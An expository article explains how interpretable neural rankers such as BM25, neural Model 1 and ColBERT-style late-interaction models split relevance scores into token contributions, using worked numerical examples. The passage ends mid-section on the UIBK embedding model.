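# Neural rankers built so that their score shows which query and document tokens drive it

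## What a neural ranker computes, and when its score splits into token contributions

A neural ranker is a neural network that takes a query and a document and returns one number, the relevance score. A search engine sorts documents by this score, highest first. A document here is any text that a system ranks, from a single paragraph to a long web page. Most neural rankers return the score without showing which words produced it. A smaller family of rankers ends in a formula simple enough for a person to split the score into contributions from individual tokens.

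*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) points out that rankers can absorb gender and ethnic bias from search logs or learn shortcuts that work for the wrong reasons. It also notes that professionals who search case law, medical literature or patents need to know where their results came from. Rankers now also select the passages given to a language model before it answers a question, so a passage that scores high because of the wrong words can affect the answer.

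### Retrieve, then re-rank

Running a large network on every document for every query takes too much computation, so search systems usually work in two stages. A faster method fetches a shortlist from the whole collection, typically a hundred to a thousand documents, and the neural ranker scores and reorders only those. This second stage, called re-ranking, cannot recover documents the first stage missed. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, report that on one widely used test collection a keyword search returns about 86 per cent of the relevant passages in its top thousand results. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Querit-Reranker*, report that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from fetched documents, commonly relies on the same two stages.

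The cheap method is often BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s. Its score is a sum over the words that the query and the document share:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\text{df}(t)+0.5}{\text{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\text{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

- The logarithm rewards rare words: *N* is the number of documents in the collection and df(*t*) the number that contain the word *t*.
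- The fraction rewards repetition, with diminishing returns: tf(*t*,*d*) is how often *t* occurs in the document, and the fraction never exceeds *k*₁ + 1.
- The ratio *l_d*/*L* compares the document's length with the average length, so that long documents gain no advantage from sheer size.
- The constants *k*₁ and *b* set how fast repetition stops paying and how much length matters.

Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 contain "shingles" and 20,000 contain "symptoms". For the query "shingles symptoms", BM25 with *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4 gives a score of 12.94 to a passage of average length that uses "shingles" twice and "symptoms" once. "Shingles" contributes 9.05 and "symptoms" 3.89. Because the score is a sum of contributions from each query word, researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable, as Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) note in *Explainability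 of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*.

BM25's weakness is that it only counts words that appear in both the query and the text. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the phrase "star-crossed lovers" adds nothing to a text's score for the query "tragic love story".

### Tokens, embeddings and the cross-encoder

Neural rankers compare vectors instead of strings, so they don't need exact matches. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018 and that underlies much of the research on neural ranking, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits many words outside it. The splits follow no linguistic logic. For example, Lin and colleagues note that "walking" stays whole while "biking" becomes "bi" and "king". A word's contribution is therefore the sum of the contributions of its pieces.

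A network called the encoder turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. A context-free embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "shingles" has one vector whether the text is about roofing or the disease. A contextualised embedding also depends on the surrounding text. BERT produces contextualised embeddings by passing the sequence through 12 or 24 layers (in its two most common sizes). In every layer, each position can draw on all the others, so the final vector at "shingles" also carries information about the surrounding tokens.

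Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, built the standard neural re-ranker out of this model. They joined query and document into one sequence of at most 512 tokens: a special classification token (usually abbreviated CLS), the query, a separator token, the document, and another separator. A ranker that takes both texts together in this way is a cross-encoder. The classification token stands for no word. In training, the network learns to collect in that token's final vector whatever bears on relevance, and one small layer converts the vector into a probability:

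$$s(q,d)=\text{softmax}(h_{\text{CLS}}\,W+c)_1$$

Here *h* is the final vector of the classification token, *W* and *c* are learned weights, and the subscript picks out the class "relevant" from the two classes "relevant" and "not relevant". The formula sums over the coordinates of a single vector, 1,024 of them in the larger BERT, and no coordinate corresponds to a word. The final vectors of the query and document tokens do not enter the formula.

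This design is still in use. The larger of the two rankers that Zhong and colleagues released had the highest average score of any publicly available model on a multilingual re-ranking leaderboard in late August 2026. It puts the classification token at the end of the sequence and subtracts the probability of low relevance from that of high relevance, but it still computes the score from that token's vector alone.

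### Measures and test collections

Nogueira and Cho's cross-encoder reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.365, more than double plain BM25's 0.167. MRR is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. MRR@10 considers only the top ten documents and gives a query zero if none of them is relevant. The other common measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), credits every relevant document by its degree of relevance, with less credit for lower positions. The total is then divided by that of the best possible ordering, so a perfect list gets 1. Many papers multiply both measures by 100.

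Most of the experiments on readable rankers use one of three test collections:

- MS MARCO, from Microsoft, combines hundreds of thousands of real questions to the Bing search engine with 8.8 million web passages (or, in a companion set, 3.2 million full documents), and human annotators marked about one relevant passage per question.
- The TREC Deep Learning track, an annual evaluation that ran from 2019 to 2023, took its texts from MS MARCO but had assessors at the US standards institute NIST grade many results per question on a four-point scale.
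- BEIR, which Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, assembled from 18 datasets and nine kinds of search task, tests rankers by nDCG@10 on material they have not trained on.

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* that rankers prompting a large language model overtook BERT-style ones in the track's last year. Results on BERT-based rankers therefore show how much ranking quality is lost by making the last step readable, relative to an opaque model of the same generation, which may not be the best ranker available today.

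### The aggregator layer and the match matrix

To make a score show which tokens drive it, a designer has to change the inputs to the ranker's last step. Boytsov and Kolter (2021), in *Exploring Classic and Neural Lexical Translation Models for Information Retrieval*, put what they call an aggregator layer on top of the encoder. This layer combines values for single tokens, or for pairs of tokens, into one score.

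Many aggregator layers start from a match matrix: a table with one row per query token, one column per document token, and in each cell a similarity between the two, often the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For the query "symptoms shingles" and the four-word document "shingles causes a rash", the matrix might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token):

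| | shingles | causes | a | rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **symptoms** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **shingles** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

"Symptoms" occurs nowhere in the document, yet it finds a fair match in "rash". BM25 would have given it nothing.

### What it means for a score to split

A score decomposes over tokens if it equals a sum of token contributions plus a remainder:

$$s(q,d)=r(q,d)+\sum_{t}c_t(q,d)$$

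Any score can satisfy this equation, because it can be divided equally among the tokens. The definition of a score-level contribution therefore also requires the ranker's own formula to compute each *c_t* from values at token *t*, such as the token's embedding or the cells in its row or column.

The score is easiest to split when the aggregator adds up all eight cells of the matrix, which gives 3.2. The query tokens contribute 1.4 ("symptoms") and 1.8 ("shingles"). The document tokens contribute 1.3 ("shingles"), 0.6 ("causes"), 0.2 ("a") and 1.1 ("rash"). Both splits add up exactly to the score. ColBERT, a ranker that encodes the query and document separately, adds up only the largest cell in each row.

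Other formulas use multiplication. Apart from a division by document length, Boytsov and Kolter's layer multiplies the row totals, which here gives 1.4 × 1.8 = 2.52. The product does not split into additive shares, but its logarithm does, with 0.336 for "symptoms" and 0.588 for "shingles" adding up to 0.924. Sorting documents by the logarithm gives the same order as sorting by the score. The logarithm does not split in the same way across document tokens, because the logarithm of 1.4 is not the sum of the logarithms of the four cells in the first row. We can still rank the document tokens within a row and give each a percentage of the row total. For example, "rash" supplies 0.6 of the 1.4 in the first row and is the strongest match for "symptoms". But the formula does not determine how many points of the logarithmic score each document token is worth.

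A score can also split cleanly over the query and not at all over the document. Mitra, Craswell and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Query Term Independence Assumption for Efficient Retrieval and Ranking*, built such a ranker from BERT. They ran the network once for each query word, paired with the whole passage, and added the results:

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\phi(t,d)$$

The total is an exact sum of one amount per query word, so a reader can see which parts of the query the passage matched, but not where in the passage. BERT is still opaque within each run, and φ isn't divided among the passage's words. Scoring each query word separately lowered MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.356 to 0.333, a modest drop for such a restriction.

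The remainder *r* is the part of the score not attributed to any token. It affects the ranking only when it differs between documents, since a constant shifts every score by the same amount. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Rerankers with Contextualized Late Interaction* (2023) describes retrieval models that add a score from the classification vector to the scores from the tokens, and in these models the remainder can change the order. Suppose the token contributions of two documents sum to 7.2 and 7.0, and their classification vectors add 0.5 and 0.9. The second document ranks higher, 7.9 to 7.7, although the token contributions alone would put the first one ahead.

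### Contribution to the score, effect of the text

A token's score-level contribution is the amount that the formula assigns to it. This is distinct from its text-level effect, which is the change in the score when someone deletes the token from the text and reruns the whole model.

In BM25, a token's contribution nearly equals the drop in score when that token is deleted. "Symptoms" contributed 3.89 points in the earlier example. If the passage has 100 words, deleting "symptoms" lowers the score by 3.88. The difference of 0.01 comes from the length factor, because the passage is now slightly shorter than average, which slightly raises the contribution of "shingles".

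With contextualised embeddings the gap can be much wider, because each word also affects the vectors of the words around it. In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) measured the importance of a query word by dropping its terms from ColBERT's sum and checking how far the ranking changed. The word stayed in the query, so the encoder had already mixed it into the other embeddings. They found that in the query "the symptoms of shingles", the word "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents. The formula is arithmetically correct to credit those points to "of", but it would be wrong to conclude that the preposition itself matters to the ranking. Boytsov and Kolter's term "last-layer interpretability" describes this limit fairly, since the split is exact from the embeddings onward but doesn't explain the encoder.

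A cross-encoder's score doesn't split into token contributions, but one can still measure how the score changes when the text changes. In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao and colleagues (2019) deleted one random word at a time from passages, ignoring stop words such as "the", and scored the passages again with BERT. Most deletions barely changed the score, but a few took it from close to 1 to close to 0. This is a simple form of post-hoc attribution, which assigns importance to tokens after a model is trained, rather than reading it from the scoring formula. Deletion also works on rankers whose scores do split, so one can measure how far a token's contribution differs from the effect of deleting it in the same model.

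## The neural Model 1 layer: sums over document tokens, products over query tokens

Boytsov and Kolter took the formula for their aggregator layer from machine translation. In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM built a series of five statistical models that learn which words of one language correspond to which words of another. As *Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoff of Probabilistic Structured Queries for Cross-Language Information Retrieval* (2024) explains, Model 1 pairs words independently of one another, while later models also cover how many words one word can translate into and how word order changes. In 1999, Adam Berger and John Lafferty applied Model 1 to search. They treated a query as a short translation of the document the user hopes to find.

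### The translation formula

Given a query *Q*, a search engine would ideally rank each document *D* by P(*D*|*Q*), the probability that it is relevant. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to P(*Q*|*D*) times P(*D*). If every document is equally likely before anyone types a query, only P(*Q*|*D*) affects the order. Berger and Lafferty computed it as

$$P(Q|D)=\prod_{q\in Q}\;\sum_{d\in D}P(d|D)\,T(q|d)$$

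*Q* and *D* are the whole query and document, and *q* and *d* are single tokens. P(*d*|*D*) is the share of the document's tokens that are *d*, and T(*q*|*d*) is the probability that *d* translates into *q*. The formula describes a random process that, for each query token, draws a token from the document and then draws a translation of it. Any document token could have been the source of a given query token, so the formula sums the probabilities over the document. The draws for different query tokens are independent, so it multiplies these sums over the query.

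Model 1 multiplies the support for each query token, so a document needs some support for every one. Halving the support for any one token halves the score, however well the others match. In BM25, by contrast, a very strong match on one word can make up for the absence of another.

Gao, He and Nie (2010) point out in *Clickthrough-Based Translation Models for Web Search* that the formula reduces to exact matching if each word can translate only into itself. Anything Model 1 adds to keyword search therefore comes from T.

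### Learning the table by expectation-maximisation

In the classic model, T is a table with one number for each pair of words, and learning it takes many queries paired with relevant documents. Berger and Lafferty had no such pairs, so they generated artificial queries. Karimzadehgan and Zhai (2010), in *Estimation of Statistical Translation Models Based on Mutual Information*, describe this as drawing five queries of about fifteen words each for every document, favouring words that are more common in the document than in the collection. They object that this is slow and that some words people search for may never appear in an artificial query. Gao and colleagues used the logs of a commercial search engine to train on 82.8 million pairs, each consisting of a real query and the title of a page that users had clicked.

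Even in real pairs, nobody has marked which document word led to which query word. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates T without that information. It starts with equal probabilities and repeats two steps:

1. For each query word, divide one unit of credit among the words of the paired document, in proportion to the current T.
2. For each document word, add up its credit for each query word over all pairs, and divide by its total credit. The results are the new T.

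Take two invented training pairs. The document "shingles rash" goes with the query "shingles symptoms", and the document "shingles roof" goes with the query "shingles repair". Three rounds of EM give these values:

| Document word → query word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rash → symptoms | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| shingles → symptoms | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| shingles → shingles | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

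The first round in effect counts which words occur together. "Shingles" appears in both documents, so its credit spreads over three query words, and after one round "rash" is the more likely source of "symptoms". The next round gives "rash" two thirds of the credit for "symptoms", which further raises the probability that "rash" translates into "symptoms". If the rounds continue, "rash" ends up translating only into "symptoms" and "shingles" only into itself.

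Something similar happened on real data. Gao and colleagues' table ranked pages slightly worse than a simple co-occurrence ratio after one round, but significantly better after two. They stopped after three rounds to avoid overfitting.

Boytsov and Kolter also trained a classic table as a baseline for their neural layer. A translation model works best on texts of similar length, but without stop words, the full documents in MS MARCO average 477 words and the queries about three. Boytsov and Kolter therefore cut the documents into pieces about as long as a query before running EM. They also deleted every probability below about 0.001. *Off the Beaten Path* (2016), which used Model 1 to find answers to questions, explains that very small probabilities are probably products of overfitting and reports that removing them made the ranking faster and better.

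### Smoothing and self-translation

The formula needed two repairs before it ranked documents well. The first, smoothing, deals with query words that have no translation anywhere in the document. The sum for such a word is zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The standard remedy mixes in P(*q*|*C*), the share of all words in the collection that are *q*:

$$P(q|D)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{d\in D}P(d|D)\,T(q|d)+\lambda\,P(q|C)$$

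Researchers choose the weight λ by experiment. The added term belongs to no document token, so part of each query token's factor is unattributed. That part is the same for every document, but it still affects how documents compare, because adding the same amount to a strong match and a weak one brings their ratio closer to one.

Exact matches also needed a correction. For each document word, the values of T sum to one over all possible query words, so giving probability to related words leaves less for the word itself. In a table that Karimzadehgan and Zhai trained with Berger and Lafferty's artificial queries, "everest" translates into itself with a probability of only 0.079 and into "climber" with a probability of 0.042. If another word translates into "everest" with a probability above 0.079, a document containing that word can outrank one that contains "everest".

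Their correction reserves a fixed amount α for self-translation by replacing T(*w*|*w*) with α + (1 − α)T(*w*|*w*) and multiplying the word's other translation probabilities by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 leaves only exact matching. Gao and colleagues used a similar adjustment, which raised nDCG for the top result from 0.321 to 0.331. For their classic table, Boytsov and Kolter set every T(*w*|*w*) to one value that worked well and rescaled the rest.

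### Replacing the table with a network

EM fits T to make the queries in the training pairs as probable as possible. It never compares relevant documents with irrelevant ones, as a ranker must. It also estimates each pair of words separately, so it learns little about pairs that seldom occur together. Boytsov and Kolter addressed both problems by computing T with a small neural network trained on ranking. Earlier researchers they cite had derived T from the cosine similarity of word embeddings but had not trained it on ranking.

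Boytsov and Kolter also started with a cosine similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with separate embeddings for query and document tokens. With context-free embeddings, it ranked documents less accurately than the classic table. They settled on the network described below.

1. The encoder supplies an embedding for the query token *q* and one for the document token *d*.
2. The network normalises each embedding, squeezes its coordinates into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function, and applies a learned linear map. There is one map for the query side and one for the document side. The results are two vectors, *x_q* and *x_d*.
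3. It multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate (the elementwise or Hadamard product, written ∘) and joins *x_q*, *x_d* and the product into one long vector, *h*₀.
4. Three more linear layers, *F*₁ to *F*₃, reduce *h*₀ to one number by way of two intermediate vectors, *h*₁ and *h*₂, in which the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. A sigmoid function σ turns the number into a value between 0 and 1.

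$$h_0=[x_q,\;x_d,\;x_q\circ x_d],\qquad h_1=\text{relu}(F_1h_0),\qquad h_2=\text{relu}(F_2h_1),\qquad T(q|d)=\sigma(F_3h_2)$$

Boytsov and Kolter found the elementwise product to be a key ingredient. Its coordinates sum to the dot product, a standard measure of similarity, but keeping them separate lets the next layer weight each one and combine it with others.

The values of T fill a match matrix, and the aggregator averages each row and multiplies the averages:

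$$s(Q,D)=\prod_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}T(q|d_i)$$

Here |*D*| is the number of tokens in the document. The sum now runs over positions instead of distinct words, because two occurrences of a word can have different contextualised embeddings. This last step has no learned weights. The network that computes T is opaque, so a reader can see that "rash" supports "symptoms" with a value of 0.20 but not how the network arrived at 0.20.

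When the two tokens are identical, Boytsov and Kolter set T to a constant, *p*_self, and multiply the network's output for every other pair by 1 − *p*_self. An exact match therefore has the same value for every word, rare or common, unlike in BM25. They report that this scheme was crucial for training the context-free version well.

### Why T is a similarity and not a probability

In the classic table, the translation probabilities for each document word sum to one. The neural layer drops this requirement because enforcing it would mean running the network on each document token with all of the roughly 30,000 possible query tokens, which Boytsov and Kolter judged impractical. They therefore call T a similarity function rather than a true probability distribution.

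Because the neural layer's values for a document word don't have to sum to one, a value of 0.20 for "rash" and "symptoms" doesn't mean that a fifth of the people looking for a text with "rash" in it type "symptoms". In the classic table, a vague document word that goes with everything has to divide a total of one among all its translations, so each gets little. Nothing in the neural layer's formula stops such a word from having a high similarity to every query token, and only training can keep it low.

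### Training, and what the layer leaves out

Boytsov and Kolter trained the embeddings and the aggregator layer together, on 357,000 MS MARCO queries for documents and 789,000 for passages. For each query, every pass over the data used one relevant text and one other text, drawn from the 500 best results of a keyword search. The training signal was a margin loss:

$$L=\max\big(0,\;m-s(Q,D^{+})+s(Q,D^{-})\big)$$

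The loss is zero when the score of the relevant text *D*⁺ exceeds that of the other text *D*⁻ by at least the margin *m*; otherwise it grows with the shortfall. Training changes the similarities only through their effect on this difference in scores. A high T therefore means that the token pair helped separate relevant texts from plausible wrong ones. The two tokens are often related in meaning, but they need not be.

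The BERT version takes the same joint sequence as a cross-encoder, including the classification token. The aggregator doesn't use that token's final vector, so the whole score is computed from similarities between query tokens and document tokens, although the classification token can still affect the other tokens' vectors inside the encoder. Earlier rankers with an aggregator on top of BERT had gained accuracy by adding the classification vector. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* that the neural Model 1 reached the same accuracy on MS MARCO without it.

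### The context-free version and the BERT version

The aggregator is the same for context-free and contextual embeddings. Boytsov and Kolter trained the context-free embeddings from scratch for 32 passes over the data. The contextual embeddings come from the last layer of BERT, which they first trained further on the text of the collection and then trained on ranking for one pass.

The context-free version is too weak to rank well alone, so Boytsov and Kolter added its score to BM25's. They divided the logarithm of the Model 1 score by the number of query words and the BM25 score by the total rarity weight of the query words, then learned how much each should count. Boytsov (2020), in *Traditional IR rivals neural models on the MS MARCO Document Ranking Leaderboard*, normalised the scores of classic Model 1 tables in the same way. Both parts are sums over the query, so the combined score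 can still be split by query word. Their BM25 works on dictionary forms of words and the neural layer on BERT's word pieces, so a reader has to add up the pieces of each word before combining the two parts.

The BERT version has to cope with the limit of 512 tokens per sequence. Boytsov and colleagues describe how it handles a long document:

1. Split the document into consecutive chunks of 477 tokens that don't overlap. The remaining 35 places hold the query, padded to a fixed length, and three special tokens.
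2. Run BERT once per chunk, each time with the full query in front.
3. Collect the final vectors of all document tokens from all chunks, and apply the Model 1 layer to them as if they came from one sequence.

Boytsov and Kolter used only the first three chunks of a document, or 1,431 tokens. Many other rankers score each chunk separately and then combine the scores, for example by keeping the highest. Training them chunk by chunk means assuming that every chunk of a relevant document is relevant. The Model 1 layer doesn't need this assumption because it produces one score for the whole text, and the training signal applies to that score. Its row sums can also be split by chunk, so a reader can check which chunks support a query token. However, a token at the end of one chunk has no access to the rest of its sentence in the next.

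### Splitting a score: "shingles symptoms"

This example uses the query "shingles symptoms" and two four-word documents, A ("rash shingles pain the") and B ("roof shingles repair the"). All values are invented, each word counts as one token, the embeddings are context-free, and *p*_self is 0.50.

| Document A | rash | shingles | pain | the | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shingles** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
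| **symptoms** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

| Document B | roof | shingles | repair | the | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shingles** | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| **symptoms** | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Document A scores 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 and document B scores 0.16 × 0.04 = 0.0064, so A ranks first. Boytsov and Kolter write that the product form makes it easy to find the word pieces with the largest contributions, but it isn't obvious what "largest" means for a single document. Natural logarithms turn A's score into the sum −1.609 − 1.897 = −3.507 (with rounding), where the first term belongs to "shingles" and the second to "symptoms". These terms are always negative because every factor is an average of numbers below one, so query tokens differ only in how much they lower the score.

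A's factors, 0.20 for "shingles" and 0.15 for "symptoms", do not show which token contributed more, because their relative size depends on a scale that training does not fix. If the network gave "symptoms" similarities twice as high in every document, every score for this query would double and the ranking would stay the same, but A's factors would be 0.20 and 0.30, and "symptoms" would look like the larger contributor.

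Comparing two documents removes the problem, because any such rescaling cancels out:

$$\log\frac{s(Q,A)}{s(Q,B)}=\sum_{q\in Q}\log\frac{P(q|A)}{P(q|B)}$$

P(*q*|*A*) here is the row average. The left side is log(0.03/0.0064) = 1.545. "Shingles" contributes log(0.20/0.16) = 0.223 and "symptoms" log(0.15/0.04) = 1.322, or 86 per cent. Both documents contain "shingles", so it adds little to the difference between their scores. A scores higher mainly because its tokens give "symptoms" a higher average probability, although neither document contains that word.

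This answer holds for B but may not hold for another document. Let document C be "fever rash pain the", with averages of 0.08 for "shingles" and 0.18 for "symptoms" and a score of 0.0144. A's lead over C is 0.734. "Shingles" contributes 0.916 and "symptoms" −0.182, so "shingles" accounts for more than the entire lead and "symptoms" counts against A. If we instead compare A with the average logarithm of all three documents, the two words contribute the same amount, 0.380 each. All three splits are correct, so an explanation of a Model 1 score should name its reference document. The next document in the list suits someone asking why one result ranks above another, and the average of the shortlist suits someone asking why a document ranks high at all.

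### Reading the document side

Within a row, each document token supplies a simple share of the total. In A's "symptoms" row, which totals 0.60, "pain" supplies 0.28, or 47 per cent, "rash" 33 per cent, "shingles" 17 per cent and "the" 3 per cent. In the "shingles" row, the exact match supplies 62.5 per cent and "rash" 25 per cent.

Unlike these percentages, the effects of removing tokens on the logarithm don't add up. Setting the "pain" cell in the "symptoms" row to zero lowers the logarithm by 0.629, and doing the same to "rash" lowers it by 0.405. Setting both to zero lowers it by 1.609, well above the sum of the two separate drops, because removing a token has a larger effect when less of the row's total remains.

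For small changes, the shares do have an exact meaning and can be added across rows. "Rash" has 25 per cent of one row and 33 per cent of the other, a total of 0.58, so if all similarities involving "rash" rose by 1 per cent, the score would rise by about 0.58 per cent. The same sum is 0.79 for "shingles", 0.57 for "pain" and 0.06 for "the", and the four sums total two, the number of query tokens. Sorting by these sums ranks the document tokens for the whole query without a reference document.

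Deleting a token from the text also changes the divisor, because the layer averages over document tokens. If someone deletes "the" from document A, the row totals hardly change but the divisor falls from four to three. The averages become 0.260 and 0.193, and the score rises from 0.030 to 0.050. So "the" has a small positive share in both rows, but its presence in the text lowers the score. Even deleting "pain", the best match for "symptoms", lowers the score only to 0.026, because the average for "shingles" goes up. The effect is smaller in longer documents. In a document of 100 tokens, deleting one with no similarity to the query raises each factor by about 1 per cent. But at any length, a token that matches a query word worse than the document's average lowers the average for that word.

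### Exporting the context-free model to a table

In the context-free version, T depends only on the two tokens, not on the surrounding text, so it can be computed in advance for every pair in the vocabulary. For 30,000 tokens, that means 900 million pairs. Boytsov and Kolter did this, discarded all values below 0.0001 and stored the rest in a sparse table. The export took three minutes. The table has the same format as one learned by EM, so the program they had written for the classic model can run it on an ordinary processor, with only a small loss of accuracy.

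After the export, the neural network is no longer needed for ranking. The table and the formula are the complete Model 1 part of the ranker, so a person can read it in full and recompute any score by hand. The table has millions of entries, but explaining one result takes far fewer. Without stop words, an average MS MARCO query has 3.5 words and an average passage about 31, so roughly a hundred entries determine the score.

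The sample entries that Gao and colleagues printed from their EM table include both reasonable and odd translations. "Titanic" translates into itself (0.562) and then into "ship", "movie" and "pictures", which is reasonable. "Pontiff" translates into itself (0.173) and "pope" (0.098), but its next translations are "playground" (0.037) and "wally" (0.031), which look like accidents of the click data. "Vista" translates into "Windows" and "download", although in "Sierra Vista", a city in Arizona, it has nothing to do with software. A table of single words has one entry for both uses, so Gao and colleagues added a second table for whole phrases.

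A reader who finds a bad entry can also correct it. Setting "pontiff" → "playground" to zero changes a score only when the query contains "playground" and the document contains "pontiff", and the reader can calculate each change beforehand. Changing one weight inside the original network, by contrast, could shift the similarity of any pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The table is harder to read with BERT's word pieces than it would be with whole words, because some entries are for fragments that mean little on their own.

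Anyone who wants to inspect such a table may have to train the network first. According to its documentation as of October 2022, Boytsov's open-source toolkit FlexNeuART (Flexible classic and NeurAl Retrieval Toolkit) left out the neural Model 1 code because a third party's patent might cover it.

The BERT version has no equivalent table for looking up a pair of words in advance. Its similarity for "rash" and "symptoms" depends on the rest of the query and the surrounding chunk, so it can differ between documents and even between two occurrences in the same document. A reader can still print the match matrix for a particular query and document and split the score exactly as in the shingles example.

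## Layers that keep only the best match: ColBERT, COIL and SPLADE

The Model 1 layer averages over every document token, so even "the" affects the result. A simpler rule takes the largest cell in each row of the match matrix, which is the best match for that query token, and adds these maxima up. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, built a ranker on this rule, which they call MaxSim:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i}\;\max_{j}\;u_i\cdot v_j$$

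Here *u_i* is the embedding of the *i*-th query token and *v_j* that of the *j*-th document token. ColBERT scales all embeddings to length one, so each cell is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. The layer itself has no learned weights.

ColBERT's encoder is BERT followed by a linear map that shrinks each embedding to 128 numbers. It encodes the query and the document separately, and their embeddings are compared only in the match matrix, a design that Khattab and Zaharia named late interaction. A search system can therefore compute all document embeddings before any query arrives. Separate encoding also makes the matrix a little easier to interpret than the one in the BERT version of Model 1, because the embedding of "pain" in a given document depends on that document but not on the query.

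### Splitting a MaxSim score

The two match matrices from the Model 1 example show how the rules differ. For the query "shingles symptoms", document A ("rash shingles pain the") has a maximum of 0.50 in the "shingles" row, from the exact match, and 0.28 in the "symptoms" row, from "pain", so its MaxSim score is 0.78. Document B ("roof shingles repair the") scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. A's lead of 0.18 comes entirely from "symptoms". "Shingles" supplies 64 per cent of A's score but adds the same 0.50 to B's, so this explanation also needs a reference document.

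Each maximum comes from one cell, so the score also splits exactly over the document tokens, which Model 1's logarithm prevented. In A, "shingles" contributes 0.50 and "pain" 0.28. "Rash" matched both query words at 0.20 but contributes nothing under MaxSim, because another token scored higher in each row. Under Model 1 it was about as important as "pain".

"Pain" contributes 0.28 to A's score, but removing its column from the matrix lowers the score by only 0.08, because "rash" becomes the best match for "symptoms". The loss is the gap between the best match and the runner-up. Removing both columns lowers the score by 0.18. A token that contributes zero can therefore still be relevant. When the top two matches are close, a tiny change in the embeddings can move the whole contribution from one word to the other, so a useful explanation also lists the runner-up.

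Khattab and Zaharia chose the maximum because it takes little computation and lets a search engine look up the nearest document embeddings for each query embedding, without comparing the query with every document. In a test with smaller, five-layer models, MaxSim also ranked documents better than a version that averaged the similarities in each row. They concluded that matching individual query words to particular document words matters.

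### Amounts that belong to no word

The example leaves out most of what ColBERT adds up. ColBERT turns every query into 32 embeddings, which come, in order, from BERT's classification token, a marker that labels the text as a query, the query's own tokens, and copies of BERT's mask token that fill the remaining places. BERT was trained to guess words hidden behind the mask token, so the embedding at each mask position depends on the rest of the query. Each of the 32 embeddings has its own best match in the document, which counts towards the score.

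The masks let the model learn to expand the query with new terms or give more weight to existing ones, and ranking quality dropped noticeably when Khattab and Zaharia left them out. But nobody can say which word a given mask stands for. Hofstätter, Khattab and colleagues raise this objection in *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) and leave the masks out of their own model.

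If "shingles" and "symptoms" are one token each, only two of the 32 maxima belong to words of the query. If the other 30 were on average just 0.007 higher for B than for A, they would add 0.21 to B's side and more than cancel A's lead of 0.18. The best match for a mask is usually an ordinary document token, so a reader can see that the masks match "repair", for example, but not which part of the query is responsible.

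Conversely, the best match for the query word "symptoms" may be the document's own classification token or marker. In that case, the amount added to the score can be attributed to the query word but not to any document word. ColBERT deletes the embeddings of punctuation marks from the document, so they cannot be the best match.

Some late-interaction models add a score for the text as a whole. ColBERTer, the model that Hofstätter and colleagues built, computes the dot product of the two classification vectors and mixes it with the MaxSim score:

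$$s=g\cdot s_{\text{CLS}}+(1-g)\cdot s_{\text{token}}$$

The weight *g* is a single learned number between 0 and 1. The first term is a remainder that differs between documents and can matter more than the words. Hofstätter and colleagues tested a small version that matches only identical words and uses eight numbers per embedding. On MS MARCO passage ranking, its MRR@10 was 0.131 with the token part alone, 0.326 with the classification part alone, and 0.375 with both. In that version, a display of word scores would add up correctly but explain little about why one passage ranks above another.

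### UIBK: a whole-text score inside the sum

Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, put the whole-text score inside MaxSim itself, so that software written for ColBERT can run their model unchanged:

1. The encoder produces the token embeddings and also one dense vector of 768 numbers for the whole text.
2. A fixed projection reduces the dense vector to 381 numbers and cuts it into three slots of 127. Another one reduces each token embedding to 127 numbers.
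3. Every slot and every token embedding receives one extra coordinate, a tag, which is positive for tokens and negative for slots.
4. The slots replace the vectors at the first three positions, which would otherwise belong to the classification token, the query or document marker, and a prompt word.

The tags keep slots and tokens apart. When MaxSim multiplies two vectors, tags of the same sign add a positive constant to the similarity (0.1 for two tokens, 0.775 for two slots), and tags of opposite signs subtract 0.28. The best match for a slot is therefore always another slot. The best match for a token is always a token, provided that some document token has a cosine above 0.08 with it. Abdallah and colleagues checked this on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR with 13 datasets and about 50 queries in each, and found no mixed match. The MaxSim score then equals

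$$C(q)+0.9\left(\sum_i\max_j\,u_i\cdot v_j\;+\;0.75\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}g_k\cdot g'_k\right)$$

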